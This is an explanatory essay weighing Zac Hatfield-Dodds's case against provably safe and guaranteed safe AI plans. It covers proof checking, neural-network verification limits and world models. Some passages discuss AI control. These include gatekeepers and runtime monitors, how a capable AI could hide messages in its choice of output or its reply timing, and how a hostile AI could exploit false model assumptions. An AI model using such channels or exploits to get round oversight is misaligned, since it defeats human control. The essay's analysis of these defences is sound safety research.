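# Zac Hatfield-Dodds's case against provably safe and guaranteed safe AI plans

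## What is in dispute: tests, proofs and two plans for safe AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is a programmer at the AI company Anthropic. He likes formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case, and he wants it as one safety method among many. But he thinks plans to make advanced AI safe by proof can deliver far less than their advocates promise. In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he had seen a lot of papers that "substantially over-claim".

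Hatfield-Dodds was halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification when he joined Anthropic, as he recounts in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*, the Alignment Forum's collection of his comments. He maintains Hypothesis, a Python testing library that he estimates about a million developers use. As of June 2025, he described himself on the forum LessWrong as technical staff at Anthropic, "views my own", and he began the talk by saying that he wasn't speaking for his employer or university.

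Hatfield-Dodds declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the most prominent of these plans. He gave his reasons in an August 2024 comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a LessWrong post by Goldhaber and Omohundro. He respected the paper's authors and strongly supported the research, but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches". He did not believe that anything in it would guarantee safety. He agreed that developers need high assurance before they build or deploy an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. He wants to get that assurance by extending current techniques, including experiments, and using proofs wherever they work in practice.

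### One small program, tested and proved

Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* divides the field into formal specification, the study of how to write precise, unambiguous descriptions, and formal verification, the study of how to prove code or abstract designs correct. A sorting function shows why both matter.

When a function sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order, no number in the output should be smaller than the one before it. An ordinary unit test checks this property on inputs that the programmer picks by hand, such as [3, 1, 2]. In property-based testing, the programmer writes the property once and declares what kind of input to try (here, any list of whole numbers), and a library such as Hypothesis chooses the lists. By default Hypothesis tries a hundred, and it favours cases that people forget, such as empty lists, repeated numbers and very large numbers.

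Suppose the programmer has written a bubble sort, which goes through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It should repeat this until nothing moves, but the programmer's version makes only one pass. It turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], so the handmade test passes. When Hypothesis tries [17, −4, 380, 2], the function returns [−4, 17, 2, 380], which is out of order, so the test fails. Hypothesis then *shrinks* the input to make the bug easier to see. It deletes items and tries simpler numbers, reruns the test after each change, and keeps the change if the test still fails. In this case it can delete −4 and reduce the other numbers until it reaches something like [0, 0, −1], which the function turns into [0, −1, 0]. No shorter list fails, because one pass sorts any pair correctly.

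Even if all hundred lists pass, infinitely many remain untested. A proof covers those too. Insertion sort, another method, starts with an empty list, which is already in order, and inserts one number at a time. Each number goes in at the right spot, so the list stays in order. The output is therefore in order after any number of insertions, whatever the numbers were. Languages such as Dafny have checkers that can confirm this kind of argument mechanically for real code.

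A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list has this property on every input, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. Hypothesis will never find a counterexample, and the proof is valid and one line long, but the function is useless. The fault is in the property chosen for the proof. If the programmer also requires the output to be as long as the input, a function that returns a row of zeros still passes. If the programmer instead requires every number in the input to appear in the output, and no others, a function that drops repeats passes. Requiring the output to contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as it occurred there, rules out all three functions. It took three attempts to describe the output of a task that every programmer already understands, and the description still permits a function that is too slow to use.

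### Four levels and the gaps between them

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes such failures using four levels. The top level is the *properties*, the things that should always or never be true. The next is the *specification*, which describes what the system does and may or may not ensure the properties. The third is the *implementation*, the code that does it, and the last is reality. He considers the gap between each level and the next a serious difficulty for every kind of formal method.

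A specification can look adequate and still fail to ensure the properties people wanted, as with the empty-list function. An implementation can fail to meet its specification because of an ordinary bug, like the bubble sort that stops too early, and formal verification of code is built to close this gap. Even a correct implementation can fail in reality, because programs run on physical machines. Steve Omohundro, one of the main proponents of provable safety, gives an example in the comments under the post he wrote with Goldhaber. In most memory chips, certain patterns of access flip bits in neighbouring rows, a weakness known as Rowhammer. On such a chip, a sorting function with a flawless proof can return an unsorted list, and the proof will still be valid because it covered only the program. Omohundro proposes extending the mathematics to a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and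 material physics. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this can go nearly as far as the plans for AI require.

Hypothesis links properties directly to the implementation. Its users write something that looks like a traditional unit test instead of a full specification. They give up certainty in exchange for a tool easy enough that, as Hatfield-Dodds observes, people actually use it. Testing and proof also overlap, because Hypothesis can pass some Python programs to an automated logic solver that tries to verify them outright.

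He has suggested that the same habit could help AI safety even where nobody expects a proof. Writing a safety property in code forces people to be clear about what they mean, and a computer can then search for violations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that researchers "just don't get such clean safety properties", and that he would rather test against *learned* models of what is safe, while accepting that these are imperfect. Shah's objection applies to Hatfield-Dodds's own tools as much as to proofs. If nobody can write down what "safe" means for a general-purpose AI, a random search for violations has no precise target either. The advantage of testing is that its users seldom mistake a passed test for a guarantee.

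### The 2023 plan: proofs all the way down to the hardware

In September 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark published *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They argue that a system built without a security proof probably has holes, and that a powerful AI can search for them systematically and will likely find them. But no AI, however capable, can prove a false theorem or break the laws of physics, so they want the barriers between the AI and the world to rest on theorems and physics.

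On the software side, a powerful AI may compute in any way, but before its output takes effect it must supply a program or plan and a proof that the program or plan meets requirements humans have set. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation. A small trusted checker is therefore enough, and nobody needs to understand the AI that found the proof. If the AI cannot produce the proof, Omohundro wrote in the 2024 comments, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that researchers could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

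Someone could defeat a software check by swapping the chip it runs on, so the plan also calls for provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices with a proof that they meet their specification. Processors would not run code that lacks a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also describe "provable contracts", devices that enforce agreed rules, detect any physical tampering and erase their internal cryptographic keys before an intruder can extract anything. In their later post, Goldhaber and Omohundro extend the idea, imagining graphics processors that run only constrained models, treaties enforced by hardware, and formal, provable versions of money, voting and contracts.

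Tegmark and Omohundro mean the "only path" in their title literally. They argue that no other approach can guarantee safe and controlled AGI, because any approach without proofs leaves flaws for a cleverer opponent to find.

### The 2024 plan: a framework with grades

In May 2024 a larger group, led by David Dalrymple and including Tegmark and Omohundro, published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper defines a family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI (GSAI), that includes the 2023 proposal. Every approach in the family has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

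For an AI system that controls the valves in a chemical plant, the world model would be a set of equations for how pressure responds to the valves, with allowances for worn parts and faulty sensors. The specification might be that the pressure in one tank never exceeds a certain limit. The verifier would have to show that the AI's control program keeps the pressure within that limit in every situation the equations allow.

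Dalrymple and his co-authors grade each part on a scale. World models range from none, through models learned from data, to models proven to faithfully abstract the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want. The lower grades for verifiers include ordinary testing, and the higher ones include full proof. A developer can be strong on one part and weak on another, and can improve each separately.

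The guarantee must be quantitative, but it need not be certain. In the plant, the verifier might show only that the chance of passing the pressure limit in a given year is below one in a million. Omohundro accepts this too. He wrote in the 2024 comments that a 100% guarantee is often out of reach for probabilistic programs, and that the proof should instead put a bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and his co-authors do not repeat the 2023 claim that there is only one route. They write that GSAI "may not be the only route to achieving such guarantees", and suggest automated tools that extract a readable decision procedure from an opaque network as an alternative.

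The 2023 plan promises more. It offers proof that holds against any adversary that obeys physics, from the chip upwards, and it accepts no substitute for proof. The 2024 framework allows weaker grades of assurance and small probabilities of failure, but it requires more modelling. A chip that refuses to run unproven code needs only a model of the chip and of the ways someone might attack it, whereas a GSAI system needs a model of whatever part of the outside world the AI can affect. An objection can therefore be more serious for one plan than for the other. If certainty about physical objects is unattainable, that damages the 2023 paper much more than the 2024 paper, which asks for a bound relative to a model. If the relevant part of the world is too poorly understood to model, the 2024 paper has a serious problem even at modest grades of assurance.

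Hatfield-Dodds thinks the advocates exploit this looseness. He complains that they present GSAI as suited to closed, well-understood domains, excluding natural language, when they discuss feasibility, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when they discuss its importance. He concedes that the two claims often come from different people, which weakens the charge considerably, since people in the same movement can disagree without any of them being inconsistent. One participant in the August 2024 thread described GSAI as "largely a swiss cheesey worldview", meaning one of several layers of protection that each have holes, and granted that some of the authors might seem to imply otherwise. That reading leaves little to dispute, unlike the reading of GSAI as the "only path".

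### How the argument has run since

Most of the direct exchanges took place within about six months. In August 2024, commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Hatfield-Dodds explained why he had declined co-authorship and offered bets against several of the projects on their list. One offer led to a wager over an unpickable lock. The same month, Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a longer critique along similar lines that urged extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI dates to 23 October 2024, Hatfield-Dodds argued that neural networks are too large to verify, that we know too little about the world to model it, and that verified software is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in early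 2025. Hatfield-Dodds answered briefly and apologised for not having time to write more.

The proponents have since emphasized software more. In a talk on 30 November, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using powerful neural networks to write formally verified code instead of deploying the networks directly. This is close to the one kind of proposal that Hatfield-Dodds had said he broadly liked.

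The question came up again in May 2026, when Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argued that humanity will get only one real attempt at superintelligence. Critics often assume that Eliezer Yudkowsky believes in safety proofs, because he is far more pessimistic about AI than most researchers and his institute, MIRI, once published mathematical work on the problem. But he rejected the idea, saying that proving AI safe is "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle". One commenter cited Goldhaber and Omohundro's post as evidence that some people do believe in it. Another thought Yudkowsky had gone too far, and that a sane project would still formally verify a critical core of its code. This commenter drew a comparison with cryptography, where a proof can provide much of the argument that a protocol is secure, as long as somebody also does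 the hard work of making sure that the implementation satisfies the proof's assumptions.

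## Can a neural network, or only its output, be verified?

The most direct way to prove an AI system safe would be to prove a theorem about the neural network inside it. A network is a long calculation. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. Hatfield-Dodds calls the weights of modern models "completely intractable to reason about", because even a very small model has a few billion of them and verification tools can usefully handle only much smaller objects. He also considers a tool's conclusions irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, since no machine performs that calculation.

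### Why the bounds get too wide

A verifier cannot run a network on every possible input, so it computes with ranges. Omohundro explained the simplest version, interval arithmetic, and its weakness in the August 2024 thread. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, so it calculates the lowest possible result as 0 − 1 and the highest as 1 − 0, and returns [−1, 1]. The method is sound because this interval contains the true answer, but the interval is far too wide because the method doesn't track that both x's are the same number.

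Each layer of a network works on the intervals from the layer before, so the excess compounds. If every layer doubled the width, for example, the interval after 80 layers would be 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as wide as at the start, and an uncertainty of one thousandth in the input would become a range of about 10²¹ in the output. A theorem that the output lies in that range would be true but would exclude nothing of interest, and verification researchers call such a bound vacuous.

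The error also grows with depth in real networks, though it doesn't double so neatly. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a more careful method with plain intervals in parts of three small networks that read handwritten digits. The resulting bounds differed from the careful ones by less than a millionth in the two-layer network, by up to 5.6 in the four-layer network, and by up to 792 in the six-layer network.

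One of the three remedies Omohundro named is to keep track of how quantities depend on each other. If a = x + y and b = x − y, with x and y both between −1 and 1, plain interval arithmetic puts a + b between −4 and 4. If a tool instead stores a and b as formulas in x and y, the y terms cancel and it gets the exact range, −2 to 2. The range is exact only while the formulas are linear. Most networks also contain steps such as "replace any negative number with 0", whose graph is a bent line. The tool has to enclose that line between two straight ones, which widens the computed range somewhat at each bend.

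The second remedy is to split the problem into cases, which reduces the slack. Cutting the range of x into ten pieces narrows the answer for x − x from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. But cutting each of twenty inputs into ten pieces makes 10²⁰ boxes. Leading tools usually split on the bends instead, treating the negative and positive cases of a given number separately, and each split can double the number of cases. For networks with these bends, the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Omohundro's third remedy is a stronger prover. An AI system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could search for any argument that establishes the true bound, instead of following a fixed procedure.

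### Rounding, and hardware that varies

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format has too few digits to hold 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and graphics processors, which add thousands of numbers in parallel, don't always use the same order. A language model chooses its next word from computed probabilities, so when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it chooses and therefore the rest of the answer.

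Hatfield-Dodds cited this variation when he offered to bet against verified machine-learning libraries. Omohundro didn't see it as a barrier. He argued that the number formats have exact definitions, and that a proof only needs to cover everything the hardware could do, not predict what it will do.

Another commenter replied that for a language model such as Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, running on 8-bit numbers, the enclosures would be too wide to prove anything useful. Tracking correlations helps, but tracking all of them takes exponential time. The commenter also suspected that someone who controlled the order of additions could steer the model's output to a dangerous extent. If so, the statement "this model behaves safely however the hardware rounds" is false, and no prover can prove it. A proof would have to assume that rounding errors are random. The commenter considers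 that assumption reasonable, but a proof that relies on it no longer guarantees safety against every possible adversary.

For smaller networks, Hatfield-Dodds overstates the problem of verifying with real numbers when computers round. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which many verifiers use exact arithmetic but the contest computer rounds. An input that narrowly violates a property in exact arithmetic can therefore satisfy it on the machine. The organisers settled on one software version and stopped penalising tools for discrepancies of up to 0.0001 in the output. They concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every machine. But these cases lie at the very edge of a property, and the developers of one entrant, PyRAT, state that it accounts for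 rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by either proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The table shows the best result on six kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Small changes to chosen pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 of 18 proved |
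| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | None proved, 36 of 45 refuted |
| Power-grid predictors | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance | 62 of 69 proved, 6 refuted |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | 200 of 200 proved (next best tool: 123) |
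| Aircraft collision advisers | 13,000 | The advice follows stated rules in given situations | 139 of 186 proved, 47 refuted |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 418 of 1,080 proved, 662 refuted |

The largest network whose size the organisers list is VGG16, and Llama 3 405B is almost 3,000 times larger. The contest's vision transformers are a better comparison, because language models are transformers too. These vision transformers are several million times smaller than Llama, and their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that tools might be able to verify them. Even the perfect score on them should be treated with some caution, because the designers had removed nearly all the cases with a known violation, so a wrongly reported proof would probably have gone unnoticed. The tool that scored 200, ACT, had ten answers rejected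 elsewhere in the contest. Outside the contest, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to extend certificates about a network's inner workings to BERT-tiny and GPT-2, small language models from around 2019.

The verified properties are also narrow. Most require that a small change to the input does not change the output. The sentence classifiers come closest to chatbot behaviour, since one detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that takes the list as input.

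*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which works on models with billions of parameters. It bounds the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check, such as a scan for insecure code. The program uses the model to calculate the probability of each possible next word, extends the most probable unfinished response, and repeats. It applies the check to each completed response. Suppose the completed responses that pass have a total probability of 0.90, those that fail 0.04, and the unfinished ones 0.06. The true probability of passing is then between 0.90 and 0.96, and more computing narrows that range.

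Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a verifier based on random sampling did. So Hatfield-Dodds is wrong if he means that no sound method can prove anything useful about a model of that size. But BEAVER avoids the difficulty he describes by running the model without analysing its weights. Each bound holds for only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten pieces, too many to verify one at a time. The bound also depends on the check, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

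### The gatekeeper

The proponents largely concede the argument about weights but deny that it affects their plans. Ammann wrote "I largely agree" in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and added that GSAI doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models themselves. In a comment on her post, Omohundro recommended a textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), on how to bound simpler networks, but agreed that for transformers the approach "isn't likely to be practical". Both want to use a gatekeeper, a small trusted checker like the one in the 2023 plan, to verify what the network produces.

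Suppose the specification for the chemical plant is that the pressure in the tank must never exceed 10 bar. In the world model, the pressure rises by at most 1 bar a minute while the relief valve is shut and falls while it is open. The AI must provide a control program for the valve, together with a proof.

Suppose its program reads the pressure once a minute, opens the valve if the reading is 8 bar or more, and shuts it otherwise. If a reading is below 8 bar, the pressure cannot pass 9 bar before the next reading. If it is 8 bar or more, the pressure falls until the next reading. This proves that a tank that starts below 9 bar stays below 9 bar.

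The gatekeeper checks that the proof concerns this program, this model and this limit, and that every line follows logically from earlier ones. If both checks pass, the program takes control of the valve. If either fails, the plant does not use the program and the AI can try again. Tegmark says a proof checker is about 300 lines of Python. The AI that wrote the program may have a trillion weights, but the proof does not refer to any of them.

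Some control programs are too complicated for a proof that covers their whole operation. For these, Ammann describes a variant with a simple backup controller that engineers already trust. The gatekeeper then only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the plant will stay in a state from which the backup could bring it to safety. If the gatekeeper cannot show this, the backup takes over.

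A capable AI might also hide something in a correct answer, such as a message encoded in its choice among many valid programs. Ammann would ask for a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This condition is hard to meet, and the valve program fails it because a threshold of 7.9 bar would work as well as 8. Ammann would therefore sometimes settle for a limit on how much information the choice can carry. A commenter pointed out that the time an AI takes to reply can also carry information.

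With the gatekeeper in place, Hatfield-Dodds's first argument no longer applies to these plans in general, but it does limit what an AI can hand over. Omohundro would accept a program, a control policy or a "simple network", and the contest gives an idea of how simple. The aircraft networks would qualify, and the grid networks might, although their designers note that the disturbances they tested don't exactly match physical laws. A network that spots pedestrians in a car's camera images would not qualify, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. A tool may be able to prove that small changes to the pixels leave the network's label unchanged, but not that the label was right to begin with.

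The contest tools also lack the independently checkable proofs that a gatekeeper needs. When a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers generally accept the result unless another tool finds a counterexample. Even the winner had one answer rejected. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Verified tools in place of general AI

Hatfield-Dodds gives two reasons why verified tools of the kind Tegmark proposes cannot replace work on the safety of general AI.

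One of his objections is that relying on such tools alone would be uncompetitive. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He is happy to use the software where it does, but people will go on deploying networks elsewhere, and somebody has to deal with the risks. Image classifiers give some idea of how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. Two of the contest's networks, trained so that proofs of robustness would succeed more often, classified about 57% correctly, and the proofs succeeded for only about 35% of the photographs.

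Tegmark expects the gap to close. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into ordinary code. If Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer. But people already write orbital mechanics as equations. Tegmark gives no comparable example in his talk for recognising faces or holding a conversation, and his conjecture must hold for such tasks too if software is to replace networks generally.

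Omohundro replies more broadly that a powerful AI can solve any problem people want solved just as well if it accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs. He argues that it needs no goals of its own and no freedom to act in the world. This is convincing for problems that people can state formally. Machine learning is very good at some of these, such as finding mathematical proofs. In those cases a checked proof is the finished product, so nobody needs to extract the knowledge in the network, and Hatfield-Dodds's premise is weakest.

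Many engineering tasks also have a specification that a machine can check. It can check that a plan for an electricity grid keeps every line below its rated load, that a railway schedule never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, or that a program returns a correctly sorted list. Ammann says GSAI is best suited to fields with a solid scientific understanding and no dominant chaotic dynamics, and lists grids, supply chains and research processes. She excludes most problems that depend on what individual people do, and also chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. That leaves out giving medical advice, teaching a child, negotiating a contract and managing staff. A gatekeeper could check that a reply to a patient is under 200 words, or that it names only licensed drugs, but not that the advice is sound and that the patient will understand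 it.

In the August 2024 thread, the commenter who had raised the rounding problem thought that requiring a proof for every action would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. A footnote limited this claim to a rule covering all potentially dangerous applications. The objection would not apply to a rule for power stations only, but such a rule would not cover most uses of AI. Under Ammann's post, another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. Nobody in the thread gave an estimate, though the strength of the objection depends heavily on it.

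Hatfield-Dodds's other reason is that tool AI is unstable. Once a company releases a tool that answers questions, somebody will write a program that asks it for the best next action as robot commands, carries them out, and reports the result, over and over. Only this "trivial for-loop", as he calls it, separates a tool from an agent. People now build agents in much this way. For example, two researchers made Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, in two months with Claude Code, an agent that runs a language model in a loop where it writes code, runs it and reads the results.

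The loop defeats any plan that relies on AI remaining a tool. It weakens the gatekeeper less, because the gatekeeper can run inside the loop and check every action before it takes effect. But whoever writes the loop can leave the gatekeeper out. Omohundro accepts that this is a serious problem. He wrote that it would be easier if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres that governments could regulate, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. He therefore wants the protection built into the infrastructure that such an AI might attack.

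## Does a proof about a model of the world make the world safe?

A gatekeeper can check that a proof follows from a world model, but not that the model is true. Hatfield-Dodds bases his second argument on this. He thinks the GSAI framework hasn't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the things that could go wrong and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

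The proof for the chemical plant assumed that the pressure falls whenever the relief valve is open. If the valve rusts shut, the program signals it to open and the pressure keeps rising, but the proof is still valid. A threat model would include the rusted valve, a blocked pipe, a sensor that reads low and an operator who overrides the controls. An engineer has to think of the same things to write a good world model, so the disagreement is about how much the proof adds once that work is done. It adds a lot if the control program is complicated and the equations have been tested for decades, and very little if the equations are guesses.

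In a reply to Ammann's post, a researcher who works on GSAI said that the guarantees confine any error to two gaps, one between the model and the world and the other between the specification and the world. That helps auditors, who can then ignore the AI's weights and concentrate on a model written for people to read. Ammann adds that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that GSAI at least makes them explicit. But those assumptions could still be false. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, rejects waiting for a proof of safety for the same reason Hatfield-Dodds does. People might be wrong about how the real world works, and then the AI might not behave as they proved it would.

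Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that safety depends on much more than the machine. Commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, he called safety "a system property" that includes the surrounding social and technical context, and he recommended *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson argues that an organisation must maintain safety after the design is finished, and that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk through budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover. The plant's valve may work in the year of the proof and rust five years later, after a new manager cancels the inspections. The world model can include an assumption that somebody tests the valve every six months, but the proof can't ensure that anyone does.

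Hatfield-Dodds asked proponents, as an exercise, to write a world model and a specification for a biology lab that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on protecting people from the misuse of biotechnology. Protective research can look much like dangerous work, so a rule about what happens at the bench will stop some of the research or permit some of the danger. The differences often lie in the work's purpose, the staff's training and who approved the work, which are facts about people and institutions. A specification can require a committee's signature, but then the committee decides what is safe, and the proof covers only whether the committee signed.

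### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson's post makes the case at greater length. His first limitation is that nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only proofs about rough approximations of that behavior over short periods. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that part of the landing computer had no internal design errors. Their proof did not cover short circuits, defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but not a guarantee of landing.

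Second, he argues that most of the AI threats people worry about are too complex to model. He cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and a developer wouldn't know whose minds to model when the same chatbot reply could end up in a private email or a political speech.

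Third, even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. In 2024 researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) acknowledges the need for such data in a footnote and proposes to infer it cautiously from observations. Dickson thinks this is far too brief, since getting the data is often the most expensive part of modelling.

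Dickson's fourth limitation is that AI will provide major help only once it is superintelligent, if at all, and that this will be too late. His fifth is that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine can check the mathematics, but must also find out whether the proof describes the actual machine, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Dickson thinks this would take intensive, continuous inspection. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. Ammann would tie each certificate to its system with cryptographic authentication, and she accepts that people would also need hardware they can trust not to have been altered. Building that hardware is one of the unfinished tasks in the 2023 plan.

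Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds agree that finding proofs is not the main obstacle, and both want code verification to continue. Dickson also raises problems with starting data and with matching a proof to a machine. Hatfield-Dodds also discusses the organisation around the machine and proposes a different use of the time.

### Did Dickson criticise the right paper?

Dickson wrote that advocates mostly believe they can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world. One commenter objected that this misrepresents the 2024 paper, which allows a specification to include probabilities and grades verifiers on a scale. Another found his criticism of the 2023 paper somewhat reasonable, though uncharitable, but complained that he treated the 2024 proposal as essentially the same.

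Dickson answered that the 2023 paper hardly mentions probability, and that its claims about what an AI provably cannot do leave no room for failure. He granted that the 2024 paper discusses probability a good deal. But it argues for proofs because adversaries will look for any weakness, so he thought its interesting results would need certainty of 100% or very close to it. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one with close to 100%.

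The commenters are right about what the 2024 paper promises, but Dickson has a good point about what it needs. If a safeguard independently fails on 1% of dangerous requests, a thousand requests will almost certainly produce at least one failure. If it fails on one in a million, that chance drops to about 0.1%. A bound that low would be very useful even though it isn't zero, but somebody has to justify it, and an adversary doesn't choose requests at random.

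### Loose models that are still true

Ammann's main reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation. Such a model includes everything the real system can do, and perhaps much that it can't. For example, if a model puts a temperature below 50 degrees and the real temperature is 31, the model is imprecise but true, and anything proved for all temperatures below 50 holds for the real one.

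In a comment on Dickson's post, Omohundro gave an example from physics. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k has energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed and x is its distance from the resting point. Without friction, E stays constant, and since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). This bounds the motion forever without a simulation. Friction only removes energy, so the bound also holds for any amount of friction, even an unknown one, but it can fail if somebody adds energy by pushing the weight.

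The same approach, over-approximation, can make the plant safer if the bound is loose enough to be true but still lets the plant operate. In the plant's model, the pressure rises by at most 1 bar a minute while the valve is shut. If a fault could make it rise by 3 bar a minute, a tank at 7.9 bar could reach 10.9 before the next reading and break the 10-bar limit. An engineer can guard against this by putting 3 bar in the model and having the program open the valve at 7 bar instead of 8, which keeps the tank below 10. But if the model allowed a rise of 10 bar a minute, the program would have to keep the valve open all the time, and the plant could not operate.

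Hatfield-Dodds replied briefly to Ammann that it is "risible" to claim such bounds are feasible. He is wrong about tanks and springs, but he was presumably thinking of the settings where advanced AI would be dangerous. Another critic asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A commenter suggested assuming that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, letting the AI convey one bit per use, and retiring it before it has been used N times. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The assumption has the form of a sound bound, but nobody has evidence that it is true.

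Ammann's example doesn't help her much here. She cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but, as she notes, it had no certified limit on its error. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that anyone can prove one sound.

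Adversaries make the problem harder. Omohundro pointed out that engineers have built some five million bridges using simplified models, and that collapses are rare. A critic replied that the design rules work because the designers want the bridge to stand, and that he could follow every rule and still design a bridge that falls down. Omohundro agreed that current practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants models that include the possible attacks. The critic's point applies to a gatekeeper, which accepts any output with a valid proof. A hostile AI could search the acceptable outputs, and would need to find only one that exploits a false assumption in the model.

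### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares the deployed system with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious backup when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

This rejoinder fails against a conditional guarantee. The plant's proof establishes that the tank is safe *if* the pressure rises by at most 1 bar a minute, and a monitor can check whether that condition holds. If it detects a rise of 1.5 bar a minute, it can open the valve before the tank reaches the limit. The proof also makes the monitor more useful by listing the assumptions worth checking. Hatfield-Dodds's remark does count against unconditional promises of safety, which the 2023 paper comes close to making.

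A monitor also depends on assumptions, namely that it will detect the problem in time and that the backup will still work. If the pressure jumps by 3 bar between two readings, the monitor may detect this only after the tank has passed the limit, and a backup that uses the same rusted valve won't help. *Certified Control*, an MIT paper on self-driving cars, sets out three properties that a runtime monitor needs and argues that the classic design cannot have all three. It proposes a different design and describes tests of it in simulation and on a physical racecar.

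### Three specifications for a DNA synthesis machine

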